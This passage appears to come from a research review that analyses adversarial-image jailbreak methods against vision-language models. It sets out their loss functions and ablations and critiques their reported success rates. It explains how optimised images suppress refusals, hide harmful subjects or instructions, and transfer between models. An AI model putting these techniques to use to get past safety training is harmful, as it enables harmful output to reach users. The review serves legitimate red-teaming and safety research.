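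For images, the evidence is mostly indirect. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an image shifts a model's activations in a similar direction across prompts, and that the size of the shift helps distinguish jailbreak images from harmless ones. LLaVA-1.5 refused all 63 prompts without an image, but only 15.9% of them with a jailbreak image. The audit identified refusals by looking for refusal phrases at the start of each reply, so the other 84.1% of replies could be answers, evasions or nonsense.

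Azulay and colleagues measured the refusal signal in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. At each layer, they took the highest similarity between the activations and the refusal direction over the last three prompt tokens. In the later layers, harmful text produced the strongest signal and harmful pictures a moderate one. When a harmless object replaced the harmful one in the picture, the signal almost disappeared.

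Changing the image can therefore change the refusal signal. It is less certain that an attacker can do this with pixel noise. These pictures no longer showed the harmful object, and a working safety mechanism should produce a weak signal when nothing harmful is visible. The signal was also low when the researchers made the same kind of substitution in text, so the effect isn't specific to images. A gradient-optimised image would have to suppress the signal while the harmful request remained visible to the model.

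*Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (2025) comes closest to optimising an image with an internal objective. The method trains a small network to predict, from a VLM's activations, how likely an input is to jailbreak it, then adjusts the image to raise that predicted probability. This objective is less open-ended than moving away from the refusal direction because it targets a jailbreak rather than the absence of a refusal. However, it depends on the predictor's accuracy, and an optimiser may find images that raise the prediction without affecting the VLM's replies.

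### Turning attention away from the instructions

Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, target a different part of the network. When a language model writes a token, its attention mechanism decides how much information to take from each earlier position, using weights that add up to 1. They argue that the model stays safe by repeatedly attending to the start of its context, which holds any safety instructions and the markers that show who is speaking. In outline, their loss is

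$$L(v) = L_{\text{target}}(v) + \alpha A_{\text{prefix}}(v) - \beta A_{\text{image}}(v)$$

Here $A_{\text{prefix}}$ is the attention from the reply's tokens to the start of the context, averaged over the last few layers, and $A_{\text{image}}$ is their attention to the image. The first added term suppresses attention to the instructions, and the second anchors the reply to the image. $L_{\text{target}}$ is an ordinary loss with a positive target. That target is the 66 hateful sentences of Qi and colleagues in the main results, and a set of harmful answers that begin with agreement in the ablations.

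The case for the extra terms rests on what the paper calls gradient conflict. At each step, Li and colleagues compared the gradient of the target loss with the gradient of attention to the start of the context. A cosine similarity below −0.5 indicates severe conflict, in which the change that best lowers the target loss would also increase attention to the instructions. This happened in 11% of steps with the full method and 20% with the target loss alone, so most steps had no severe conflict even without the extra terms.

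On Qwen-VL, a 2023 model, the full method had a 94.4% attack success rate on AdvBench as judged by Llama Guard 3, compared with 68.8% for the corpus objective alone. The ablations on LLaVA-1.5 are harder to interpret. Their results are average success rates over four sets of harmful requests, taken from two of the paper's experiments.

| Loss | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
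| Target only | 60.4% | 65.2% |
| Target and suppression | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| Target and anchoring | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Target and stronger anchoring | Not tested | 81.2% |
| All three terms | 80.9% | 82.2% |

The paper concludes from the first experiment that suppression and anchoring each depend on the other. In the second, however, anchoring with a higher weight did almost as well without suppression. That makes sense because attention sums to 1, so any attention the image gains comes from other positions. Doubling the weight on suppression without anchoring lowered the success rate to 53.9%, below that of the target loss alone.

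The results also vary widely between runs. The full configuration, apparently unchanged, scored 72.7% in a test of different layers, about eight to ten points below its scores elsewhere. In another test, the success rate fell from 72.9% to 64.9% and then rose to 81.9% as the allowed change to the image grew. The gain from adding suppression alone, between 2.6 and 9.2 points, is within this variation.

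A more basic problem is that if attention to the start of the context keeps the model safe, an attack that increases this attention should fail. With an ordinary image, 34.2% of the attention in LLaVA-1.5's replies went to those tokens. With an image optimised on the corpus objective, this share rose to 60.1%, yet the attack succeeded 56.5% of the time. (The same table lists this change as a fall of 12.9%, but a diagram elsewhere in the paper repeats the 60% figure.) LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL also mostly have only formatting markers there, not safety instructions.

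To test the mechanism, Li and colleagues left the finished image unchanged and artificially raised Qwen-VL's attention to the start of the context while it answered 50 requests. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 26% at the strongest setting, which they take as proof that the attack requires lost attention. But the rate was 76% at the weakest setting and 84% at the middle one, when more added attention should have lowered it further. The strongest setting also shortened the model's replies. Forcing extra attention onto any fixed set of tokens might disrupt an attack that depends on the image, and the paper includes no control for this.

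In one published success on Qwen-VL, the model's output is only a list of five very short steps, four of which start with the same words. The figures for commercial models are also inconsistent. The main text gives 52.0% for GPT-4o, while the appendix gives an average of 17.0%.

### Replies with no fixed order

Everything so far assumes a model that writes from left to right, where the first words strongly shape the rest. A diffusion VLM instead starts with a row of blanks. At each step it predicts all the missing words at once and keeps some of the predictions, until no blanks remain. It can settle the end of a reply before the beginning, so controlling the opening gives an attacker less influence over the rest of the reply.

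*GPO-V* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways these models refuse. In an immediate refusal, the model fills the reply with end-of-text markers from back to front, then writes a short refusal in the remaining space. In a progressive refusal, it starts by agreeing, then shifts to refusing as the harmful content emerges.

Their loss covers the whole reply. One term lowers the probability of refusal words and end markers at every position, and the other raises the probability of a few chosen words, such as "Sure" and "First", at particular positions, which they call anchors. The optimiser doesn't have to go through all the model's steps, because the early ones largely decide the outcome. When the researchers suppressed refusal words at the first step only and let the model continue normally, far fewer appeared in the finished reply.

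On AdvBench, the attack succeeded on 81% to 93% of requests to LLaDA-V and 82% to 89% of requests to LaViDA, two diffusion VLMs from 2025. When Pan and colleagues instead wrote an agreeing opening into the reply themselves, the rates were 9% to 11% for LLaDA-V and 1% to 2% for LaViDA. This tests whether such an opening leads to an answer, but an image optimised towards the opening can work better than the opening alone, as Rahmatullaev and colleagues found on two left-to-right models.

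The paper's ablation comes closest to answering this section's question. With only the penalty on refusal words, the model still refused, using words outside the penalized list. With only the anchors, it complied superficially at first and then refused. The paper gives inconsistent accounts of the kind of refusal that the penalty alone produces, but the model refuses in both.

A proposed defence suggests that the full attack doesn't remove the model's ability to refuse either. Inserting a single word that signals a contrast, such as a conjunction, into the reply cut the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 24.3% on LLaDA-V and from 85.6% to 18.7% on LaViDA. The image seems to block the model's usual ways of starting a refusal, but the inserted word can give it another way to start one.

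These success rates are generous because a reply counted as a success if it scored at least 6 out of 10, and the scoring guide classes a 6 as a partial violation. One published LLaDA-V example consists of five generic steps followed by a sentence declining to help. The attack also adjusts the image's internal features by default instead of its pixels, although a pixel version did nearly as well on LLaDA-V (82.8% compared with 86.4%).

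*DIVA* keeps the agreeing target and adapts it to the way these models write. The method hides a random selection of the target's words and optimises the image so that the model can restore them. With $M_k$ as the set of hidden positions in the $k$-th of $K$ partly hidden copies $\tilde a_k$ of the target $a$, the loss is

$$L(v) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|M_k|}\sum_{i \in M_k}\log p(a_i \mid \tilde a_k, v, x)$$

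The image should then favour the phrase however much of it the model has already filled in. The loss does not penalise a refusal elsewhere in the reply. The attack also rewrites the request in innocent terms and puts the harmful part into the picture as text and a photograph, which helps it independently of the loss.

On the HADES benchmark, the attack's success rate rose from 30.8% to 67.7% on MMaDA and from 23.1% to 69.1% on LLaDA2.0-Uni. On LLaDA-V it rose only from 54.0% to 58.8%, and the attack's lead over two rival attacks wasn't statistically significant. A breakdown for LLaDA-V shows that little of the effect depends on the target.

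| Input to LLaDA-V | Success on HADES |
|---|---|
| Text only | 32.9% |
| Prepared picture | 41.0% |
| Prepared picture with random noise | 44.5% |
| Prepared picture with the optimised changes shuffled | 52.7% |
| Prepared picture with the optimised changes in place | 58.8% |

Shuffling the pixel changes keeps their sizes but destroys the pattern that the optimiser found. The shuffled version still gave about two thirds of the gain over the prepared picture, so only the remaining six points can be credited to the pattern, and therefore to the agreeing target.

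The paper draws too sharp a contrast when it attributes the attack's strength to the image influencing every step of a diffusion model but only the start of a left-to-right model's output. Left-to-right models can also attend to the image each time they write a token, which the anchoring term in *Seeing No Evil* exploits.

The two diffusion attacks can't be ranked by their success rates, because the papers report very different compliance rates for LLaDA-V before any attack. In Pan and colleagues' test it complied with at most 2% of AdvBench requests, while *DIVA* reports 54.0% on HADES, with different requests and a different judge. On VLSBench, the unattacked model gave safe replies about half the time, but these were all warnings rather than outright refusals, so an objective that only suppresses refusal phrases would have almost nothing to suppress there.

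## What changes when the target is a meaning instead of exact words?

A loss that scores particular words does not reward an image for making a model agree in other words. Comparing vectors can relax this restriction, because models give similar vectors to content they treat as similar. Papers use the name "embedding matching" for two quite different methods. On the input side, an attacker changes an image until the vision encoder gives it nearly the same vector as some harmful content, which conveys what a request is about but does not push the model to agree. On the output side, an attacker compares the meaning of the words the model is about to write with that of a target sentence. Like the word-scoring loss, this pushes the model to agree.

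### Making one picture pass for another

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to make VLMs describe ordinary photographs as something else. They assumed that the attacker can't see the VLM's weights, so they optimised their images on public encoders such as CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

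Let $f$ be the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, $c$ the description the attacker wants, and $u$ a picture of it from an image generator. The attacker can then raise either of two similarities:

$$f(v)\cdot g(c) \;\;\text{(image to text)} \qquad\qquad f(v)\cdot f(u) \;\;\text{(image to image)}$$

Images matched to the text description score higher on similarity to that description, which is what they were optimized for, than images matched to the generated picture $u$. On one version of CLIP, they reached 0.57, while images matched to $u$ reached 0.30. An unrelated photograph scored 0.14, and $u$ itself scored 0.31, so the images matched to the description scored almost twice as high as an actual picture of the subject.

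That advantage disappeared on other models. Zhao and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4 what the images showed and compared its answers with the target description. The similarity was 0.417 with unaltered photographs, 0.443 with text-matched images and 0.522 with image-matched ones. On LLaVA, the three scores were nearly the same (0.388, 0.397 and 0.400). Zhao and colleagues suspect that matching the text directly overfits the encoder.

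Their third method needs only the VLM's replies. The attacker turns each reply into a vector with a text encoder and, as in Guan and colleagues' attack, makes small random changes to the image to estimate which ones bring the replies closer to the target. Starting from the image-matched pictures, this raised the similarity to 0.614 on MiniGPT-4 and 0.542 on LLaVA. This method already compares outputs by meaning. It also avoids teacher forcing, because it scores replies that the model wrote itself, but it needs a great many queries.

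None of these scores measures harm. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) later applied the query-based method to harmful requests on six VLMs from 2023 and 2024, without the image-matching stage that normally comes first. On average, the altered images did not make the models more likely to answer than a blank image did. The average success rate was 38.1% with the altered images and 39.9% with a blank one according to HarmBench's classifier, and 42.3% and 44.5% according to GPT-4.

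### A harmless question about a hidden subject

*Jailbreak in pieces*, by Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, turned image matching into a jailbreak by splitting the request in two. The text asks a generic question about "the objects in the image", and the image supplies the forbidden subject. If $h$ is the encoder's vector for the harmful content, the loss is the distance to it:

$$L(v) = \lVert f(v) - h \rVert_2$$

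The optimized image can still look harmless to a person. The attacker needs access only to the vision encoder, which developers often take unchanged from a public model such as CLIP. One image also works with many questions.

This loss doesn't include a request, a reply or a language model, so the optimisation doesn't reward compliance. The attack depends on a gap in safety training, because the models in the study had learned to refuse harmful text but not harmful pictures, and the attack's text is harmless by itself. A model that recognised the hidden subject and had learned to refuse questions about it would still refuse, however low the loss.

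Shayegani and colleagues tried four kinds of target on two VLMs from 2023, across eight categories of prohibited content. These are the average success rates.

| Source of the target vector | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words, through CLIP's text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A picture of written words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| A picture of the object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| A picture with both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

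The failure in the top row probably comes from the modality gap, which is CLIP's tendency to place images and text in separate regions of its vector space even when they match. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that an image pushed towards a text vector ends up far from any real image, where the language model can't interpret it. The weak transfer of text-matched images in Zhao and colleagues' tests is consistent with this explanation.

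LLaMA-Adapter V2's lower rates don't show that it is safer, because it may have failed to recognize the hidden subject. Its developers trained it on fewer captioned images, and it understands pictures less well.

It is less clear how far the high success rates reflect broken refusals. At best, the optimised image matches the target picture's vector, so the natural comparison is to show the model the undisguised target picture with the same question. The success tables leave this comparison out. If the undisguised picture worked as well, the optimisation would help the attacker get past a person or an image filter but would not make the model less likely to refuse.

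The paper also describes the labelling in two ways. According to the main text, three volunteers judged the outputs without seeing the inputs, but according to an appendix, the authors labelled everything and required a direct response to the prompt. Judges who hadn't seen the prompt could have recognised harmful text but couldn't have told whether it responded directly to the prompt.

The evidence that a chosen subject appears in the model's output is stronger. In another test, the user gave LLaVA an image with hidden content and an innocent request, such as writing a cover letter or an email asking for a day off. The hidden content appeared in 75% to 81% of the replies, depending on the type of target. More recently, *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) reused images that researchers had optimised only to fool classifiers, and the chosen subject appeared in about 30% of VLM captions.

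Hidden instructions work much less reliably than hidden subjects. LLaVA followed a hidden written instruction to talk like a pirate in 12% of replies at its usual sampling setting, and it never followed one to reveal its initial prompt. Even when shown the undisguised picture of the text, a model usually read the words correctly but was much less likely to follow them. Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to training, which teaches VLMs to describe images and take instructions from text.

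Which subjects work as targets also depends on the encoder. "Gun" worked well as a target word in a picture, but "pistol" worked poorly, perhaps because CLIP's training data had more examples labelled "gun". Two targets with nearly the same meaning can therefore produce attacks of quite different strength.

### Recognising a request and answering it

Input-side matching can also put the entire request into the image. *Con Instruction* (Geng, Tran et al., 2025) matched the last few image vectors to the word vectors of a harmful instruction. These targets came from the language model's own word-vector table, so they were in the same space as a typed request. That may be why a text target worked here when CLIP's text encoder had failed. The attacker needs the vision encoder, the connecting layer and the word table, but not the rest of the language model.

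The attack's success depended heavily on the measure of similarity. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the success rate on AdvBench was 1.8% with straight-line distance alone, 2.4% with cosine similarity alone, and 27.5% with both combined.

Geng and colleagues also measured whether a model understood the image, separately from whether it complied. They counted a request as recognised if the model refused it or answered it, whether superficially or harmfully. The results below are for AdvBench with no text prompt, on models from 2023 and 2024.

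| Model | Recognised | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 91.7% | 74.2% |
| InternVL, 13 billion | 80.6% | 30.9% |
| InternVL, 34 billion | 86.2% | 42.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 83.4% | 59.2% |

Both columns are generous because a request counted if any one of five replies met the standard, but the gap between them is still informative. The smaller InternVL recognized about as many requests as Qwen-VL but complied with only about half as many. A role-play text raised its recognition rate to 95.5%, but it complied with only 53.5% of requests. Almost all of its remaining failures were requests it recognized but did not comply with.

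Extra safety training further widens the gap between recognition and compliance. Fine-tuning the larger LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard, a set of safety examples that include images, cut compliance from 81.3% to 45.2% under the role-play version of the attack, while recognition fell only from 98.5% to 86.0%.

Putting requests into images seems to make safe and unsafe ones harder to distinguish in the model's activations. Geng and colleagues trained a small classifier on LLaVA's activations to tell the two apart. At the best layer, it was 87.2% accurate for typed requests and 72.4% accurate for requests in images. The loss isn't designed to produce this effect, and safety training that covers images might remove it.

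In the same study, two versions of the attack from *Jailbreak in pieces* succeeded on 22% to 45% of requests, far below the original results. Geng and colleagues say this is because an arbitrary request is hard to split into a harmless question and a picture. The original tests used categories and questions that suited the split. Geng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they counted an attack as successful if any of five replies succeeded, which should have favoured the older attack.

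### Giving credit for near-synonyms

Output-side matching keeps a target sentence and changes how the loss compares it with the model's predictions. Cui, Li and colleagues describe such a method, UltraBreak, in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. UltraBreak aims to produce an image that transfers to other models after white-box optimisation on a single model.

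At each position $t$ of the target, UltraBreak averages the word vectors $e_w$, weighted by the model's next-word probabilities:

$$\mu_t = \sum_{w} p(w \mid v, x, y_{<t})\, e_w$$

It then compares this average with the vector of the target word $y_t$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L_{\text{sem}}(v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1 - \cos(\mu_t, e_{y_t})\bigr)$$

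Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with the vectors (1, 0) for "Sure", (0.96, 0.28) for "Certainly" and (0, 1) for "Sorry". The target is "Sure".

| "Sure" | "Certainly" | "Sorry" | Average vector | Cross-entropy | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 80% | (0.196, 0.828) | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | (0.868, 0.324) | 2.30 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | (0.896, 0.128) | 0.22 | 0.01 |

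Cross-entropy is the same for the top two rows, although one model will probably apologise and the other will probably agree. The semantic loss is already low for the agreeing model, so the optimiser makes little further change to the image just to turn "Certainly" into "Sure".

Averaging can also produce a low loss when the model won't write the target. Take two other words with vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). If the model puts all its probability on one of them, the loss is 0.4. If it splits the probability equally between them, the average is (0.6, 0), which points in the same direction as "Sure", so the loss is zero even though "Sure" has no chance of appearing. Real word vectors have far more dimensions, so an exact match is unlikely, but a mix of other words can still lower the loss if their average points partly towards "Sure".

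The full method loosens the target further by comparing each prediction with a weighted average of the current target word and all the later ones. Each word's weight depends on its position and on how closely it resembles the prediction, so a prediction that looks like a later part of the sentence can count as progress. Cui and colleagues call this attention weighting, after the attention mechanism in language models, which it imitates.

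As in older objectives, UltraBreak's loss uses teacher forcing, and its target is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. The loss therefore mostly rewards the meaning "yes, here are the steps" rather than the harmful content of an answer. UltraBreak eases the overconstraint that Zhu and colleagues described in text attacks, but a model can still agree and then give nothing useful.

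### Which parts of UltraBreak matter?

Cui and colleagues optimised their image on Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model, and tested it on other models. Besides using the new loss, the attack randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image during optimisation, limits extreme pixel values, and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also changes the user's message to include instructions to list steps and to start with a set phrase.

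The ablation removes one component at a time. "Others" is the average over four VLMs not used in the optimisation, and the judge is HarmBench's classifier.

| Version | SafeBench: attacked model | SafeBench: others | AdvBench: attacked model | AdvBench: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.6% | 71.8% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Cross-entropy instead of semantic loss | 72.4% | 55.8% | 57.7% | 40.2% |
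| Semantic loss without attention weighting | 68.3% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| No image constraints | 89.8% | 52.0% | 63.3% | 29.9% |
| Text instruction only, no image | 15.9% | 40.8% | 10.2% | 25.5% |

Switching back to cross-entropy lowers transfer by 16 points on SafeBench and 17 on AdvBench. Removing the constraints lowers it more, by 20 and 28 points, so the objective can't explain the gain by itself. On SafeBench, the unconstrained image was also the most successful on the attacked model, which is a sign of overfitting, but on AdvBench it did worse on that model too.

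Most of the constraints' benefit appears to come from the random movements or the limits on pixel values. On Qwen-VL and GLM-4.1V, two of the four other models, average SafeBench success was 48% with no constraints, 66% with all constraints except the penalty on sharp differences, and 69% with all of them. Images optimised under random movement develop shapes that look like letters. Cui and colleagues argue that many VLMs respond to such shapes because developers train them to read text in pictures.

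The ablation doesn't include an unconstrained image optimised with cross-entropy, so we can't tell whether the semantic loss helps in general or only makes up for difficulties that the constraints create.

Without attention weighting, UltraBreak still compares average word vectors, so near-synonyms still earn credit, but it uses fixed weights for the later words in the target. On SafeBench, this version lost to cross-entropy on the attacked model and beat it by less than two points on the others. Most of UltraBreak's gain therefore depends on how it weights the later words, rather than on the simplest explanation, which is that it gives credit for near-synonyms. No success rate is reported for the version that looks only at the current word.

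The AdvBench figure of 41.8% for that row is unreliable because two of the four results behind it, for Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, look like they were copied by mistake from SafeBench. They match the SafeBench results to the second decimal, and the percentages correspond to whole numbers of SafeBench's 315 requests but not of AdvBench's 520.

### Where the improvement appears

The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the SafeBench results for the four VLMs that the attack did not use.

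| Input | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 22.9% | 14.3% | 80.3% | 46.0% |
| Text instruction, no image | 51.1% | 12.4% | 92.1% | 7.6% |
| Instruction and cross-entropy image | 56.8% | 20.3% | 85.7% | 60.3% |
| Instruction and semantic image | 72.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 66.0% |

Almost nine tenths of the semantic loss's advantage over cross-entropy comes from two Qwen models, one older and one newer than the attacked Qwen model. On AdvBench, they account for about three quarters of it. Cui and colleagues note that the three Qwen models come from separate training pipelines, so this is still more transfer than Schaeffer and colleagues found between VLMs that weren't nearly identical. On GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer, the cross-entropy image did almost as well as the semantic-loss image on SafeBench.

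The small difference on GLM-4.1V could easily be noise, because each version of the attack uses a single finished image. The full method's result on that model ranged from 66.0% to 72.1% when only the set phrase changed.

The LLaVA-1.6 results provide no evidence that the image helps the attack. The text instruction alone succeeded on 92.1% of SafeBench requests, and adding the full method's image lowered that to 88.3%. On AdvBench, the instruction raised the success rate from 21.4% to 91.2%, and the image added less than two points. Including this model in an average makes every version of the attack look strong.

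Results on the other three models show that the image can matter. GLM-4.1V was much less compliant when given the instruction without an image than when given the plain request. Adding the image then raised success by 58 points, to only 20 points above the plain request. On Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction alone had almost no effect, and adding the image raised success from 12.4% to 60.3%.

Weng and colleagues found that even a blank image can raise compliance, so a comparison that kept the instruction and used an ordinary picture would better isolate the effect of the optimised pattern. This problem doesn't affect the gap between cross-entropy and semantic images, because both used the same instruction and an optimised image.

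The attack had almost no effect on larger commercial models from 2025. Success rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used about 50 requests, so the rise on GPT-5 would be one extra success. Cui and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of these models relative to the one they used to optimize the images. Their tests within the Qwen family fit this explanation, since transfer generally improved when the model used for optimization was larger or the target model was smaller.

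### Does a smoother loss explain the transfer?

Cui and colleagues base their explanation on the loss landscape, which is how the loss varies as the image changes. They argue that cross-entropy makes this landscape jagged once the image has to satisfy the constraints, so the optimiser gets stuck in narrow dips that suit only the attacked model. The semantic loss is supposed to give the optimiser a smooth slope towards images that work more widely.

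To illustrate this, they plotted the loss around partly optimised images along two random directions. The cross-entropy plot has many spikes and scattered low points, while the semantic plot has a broad low region. Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*, also prefer images from flat parts of the loss landscape.

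The plots are weaker evidence than they look because they cover only two random directions, while an image of the size used has about 150,000 adjustable colour values. The two losses also have different scales. Cross-entropy can grow without limit as a target word becomes improbable, whereas one minus a cosine can never exceed 2, so some of the spikiness in the cross-entropy plot may come from its logarithm.

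A bigger problem is that a smooth loss landscape is not enough for the attack to do well. In plots of different versions of the semantic loss, the landscape was about as spiky as cross-entropy's when the loss used only the current target word, so comparing word vectors does not by itself smooth it. The landscape became smoother as the method spread the target more evenly over later words. But an even spread also gave sharper minima and irrelevant output, and the version with fixed weights transferred barely better than cross-entropy.

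A simpler possible explanation, as with Rahmatullaev and colleagues' varied replies, is that a looser target is harder to overfit. An image that can succeed through several related words may rely more on features that other models share. Both explanations predict the same ablation results, so telling them apart would require measuring smoothness across many images and comparing it with their transfer rates.

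### Similar words, different usefulness

Word vectors are a rough guide to meaning. A language model learns them from how people use words, and words with opposite meanings, such as "can" and "cannot", often appear in the same contexts. Vectors for single words also don't capture whether a sentence is true, specific or dangerous.

In the UltraBreak experiments, optimising for similarity to the target did not always serve the attacker's aim. When the target was confined to the current word, the optimised image made "Sure" the first word with near certainty. When the target was spread moderately beyond that word, some of the probability moved to the numeral 1, a reasonable way to begin a list of steps. When it was spread too widely, the most likely first token was a comma. The loss rewarded the comma because one occurs later in the target sentence, but it gets the attacker no closer to an answer.

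*Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) instead adds a term to its objective that estimates the model's tendency to refuse and to produce harmful output. This term reflects the attacker's goal more closely than word similarity does, but the optimiser can exploit any errors in the estimate.

Cui and colleagues checked the quality of their full method's answers with StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing a reply is from 0 to 1. Under attack, Qwen2-VL averaged 0.45 on AdvBench and Qwen2.5-VL averaged 0.27, compared with 0.02 or less without an attack, so at least some of the replies had substance. But they report only success rates for the ablation, so it is unclear whether the semantic loss makes the answers more useful than cross-entropy does or just makes the models comply more often.

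## Does a lower loss mean a more harmful answer?

Most of the objectives described so far compare the model's predictions with something the attacker chose in advance. Researchers often use the resulting loss to decide which image to keep. Rando and colleagues, for example, kept the one with the lowest training loss. Hao and colleagues found that the image with the lowest loss often isn't the most effective.

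### A better image at a higher loss

The researchers sorted harmful requests into 13 categories and had an image generator draw a related but harmless picture for each, such as a business meeting for fraud. They then adjusted the pixels to lower the cross-entropy loss on a small set of harmful statements and agreeing replies, making that text more likely. They saved images at many loss values, not only the final image. A classifier trained on human feedback labelled the model's replies as harmful or not.

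The image with the lowest loss succeeded on 52.4% of requests, while the most successful image had a higher loss and succeeded on 68.6%. Hao and colleagues report the same pattern across models and categories. The white-box models were MiniGPT-4 and a version of LLaVA, both from 2023.

In one example, the request was for ways small businesses could evade taxes. With an image whose loss was 1.68, the model suggested legal ways to save tax. With another, whose loss was 2.51, it gave tips for evasion. If these losses are averages per token, they correspond to typical token probabilities of 19% and 8%, so neither image came close to making the model recite its target text. With the lower-loss image, the model didn't refuse but still didn't give the requested answer, much as Zhu and colleagues found with low-loss text attacks.

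### Loss, luck and subject matter

The 16-point gap probably overstates the effect of the loss, because it compares one image fixed in advance with the best of many. Suppose 20 images are equally good, and each has a 60% chance of succeeding on each of 100 requests. The best of them would score about 69% on average by luck alone, and an image fixed in advance would have about a 1 in 16 chance of scoring 52% or less. Hao and colleagues don't give the number of images or requests behind their curve, so we can't tell how much of the gap is luck. Choosing the best image on one set of requests and testing it on another would have removed this bias.

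The images may also have differed in more than their loss. The method saves images from a single optimisation run, which would keep the starting picture the same. But the paper also reports that success rates varied between runs with different starting pictures, and it doesn't specify whether the curve compares images from one run or across those runs. Even within one run, images saved at different points differ in their pixel patterns as well as their loss.

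Subject matter had a larger effect than loss. Images made for illegal-activity requests succeeded on 70.2% of them, while images made for pornography requests succeeded on about a quarter. In a separate test, a blank image raised success substantially, an unrelated picture raised it a little more, and a matching picture worked best. The experiment therefore shows that choosing the image with the lowest loss is unreliable, but it doesn't show that a higher loss makes an image better.

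The paper's main results, success rates of 77.8% on MiniGPT-4 and 82.8% on LLaVA, come from using several images per request. Different images worked on different questions, so pooling them raises the success rate even if none is better than the lowest-loss image. A proposed defence that removes near-duplicate images cut the average success rate on MiniGPT-4 by 23 points to about 55%, close to the 52.4% for the single image with the lowest loss.

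### The flat-minimum explanation

Hao and colleagues explain their result using the idea of sharp and flat minima, from research on training neural networks. The loss climbs steeply around a sharp minimum and stays low around a flat one. The test requests differ from those used in the optimisation, which in effect shifts the loss curve. This shift may raise the loss for an image at a sharp minimum, but it barely affects an image at a flat one.

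The idea is plausible, but Hao and colleagues don't test it directly. They judge flatness from the slopes of the training loss. If the explanation is right, the image with the lowest training loss should have a higher loss on the test requests than the most successful image. They don't report that comparison.

One of the paper's experiments seems to contradict its conclusion that flat minima need fewer images. Success stopped rising after about five images in the two categories with sharper minima, but kept rising until about nine in the two with flatter minima. The flatter categories, legal opinions and financial advice, are also poor tests of a jailbreak, because even without an attack, MiniGPT-4's answers counted as harmful for 75% of the legal requests and 84% of the financial ones.

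### Other wordings and other samples

A simpler explanation is that cross-entropy measures only how likely the target's wording is, so an image can make the model more compliant without lowering the loss. Geisler and colleagues observed this in a text attack on Llama-3-8B. The loss on the agreeing opening fell at first, then rose once the model's most likely reply became harmful. They call such an objective inconsistent, meaning that a better value doesn't always indicate a stronger attack.

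The way researchers test an attack can widen the gap between loss and success. Many generate one greedy reply per request. If the first token starts a refusal with probability 51% and an answer with probability 49%, greedy decoding gives a refusal every time, although nearly half of sampled replies would start to answer. A small change in the loss can reverse the greedy result while hardly affecting what users would see. (The 20-token example in the first section shows that the reverse can also happen, with a large part of the loss falling and the behaviour staying the same.)

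In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied this using text-only attacks on four open models. They sampled many replies at each stage of an attack and scored them from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT judge. The scores tended to form two or three groups: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5.

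As the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues progressed against Llama-3.1-8B and its loss fell, the model refused less often, but the replies that weren't refusals became no more likely to be highly harmful. Beyer and colleagues first suspected that the agreeing target was the cause, since it doesn't reward a more harmful answer once the model has agreed. But they found nearly the same pattern with Geisler and colleagues' attack, which does reward harmful answers, and they could not explain why.

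### Rewarding uncertainty about the first word

If an attacker can sample many replies, the objective doesn't need to make any particular reply likely. Beyer and colleagues tried an objective with no target text, which only makes the model less certain how to begin:

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_{w \in S} p(w)\log p(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability that the reply starts with token $w$, and $S$ is a set of allowed tokens that excludes control markers. The loss is lowest when every allowed token is equally likely. A model that nearly always starts with a refusal would then start its replies in many other ways, and some of those openings may lead to an answer.

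The table compares this objective with the usual agreeing opening on 100 requests. With 50 replies, a request counts as a success if at least one reply scores above 0.5.

| Text model | One reply: agreeing opening | One reply: entropy | Fifty replies: agreeing opening | Fifty replies: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
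| Llama 3 with a circuit-breaker defence | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 trained to recover from harmful openings | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

The entropy objective did worse on every model when judged on one reply. With 50 replies, the two objectives did about equally well, and the gaps of three to eight requests in 100 could easily be chance. The number of replies also changes which model looks safer. With the agreeing target, Gemma 3 resisted more often than Llama 3.1 when judged on one reply, but less often when judged on 50.

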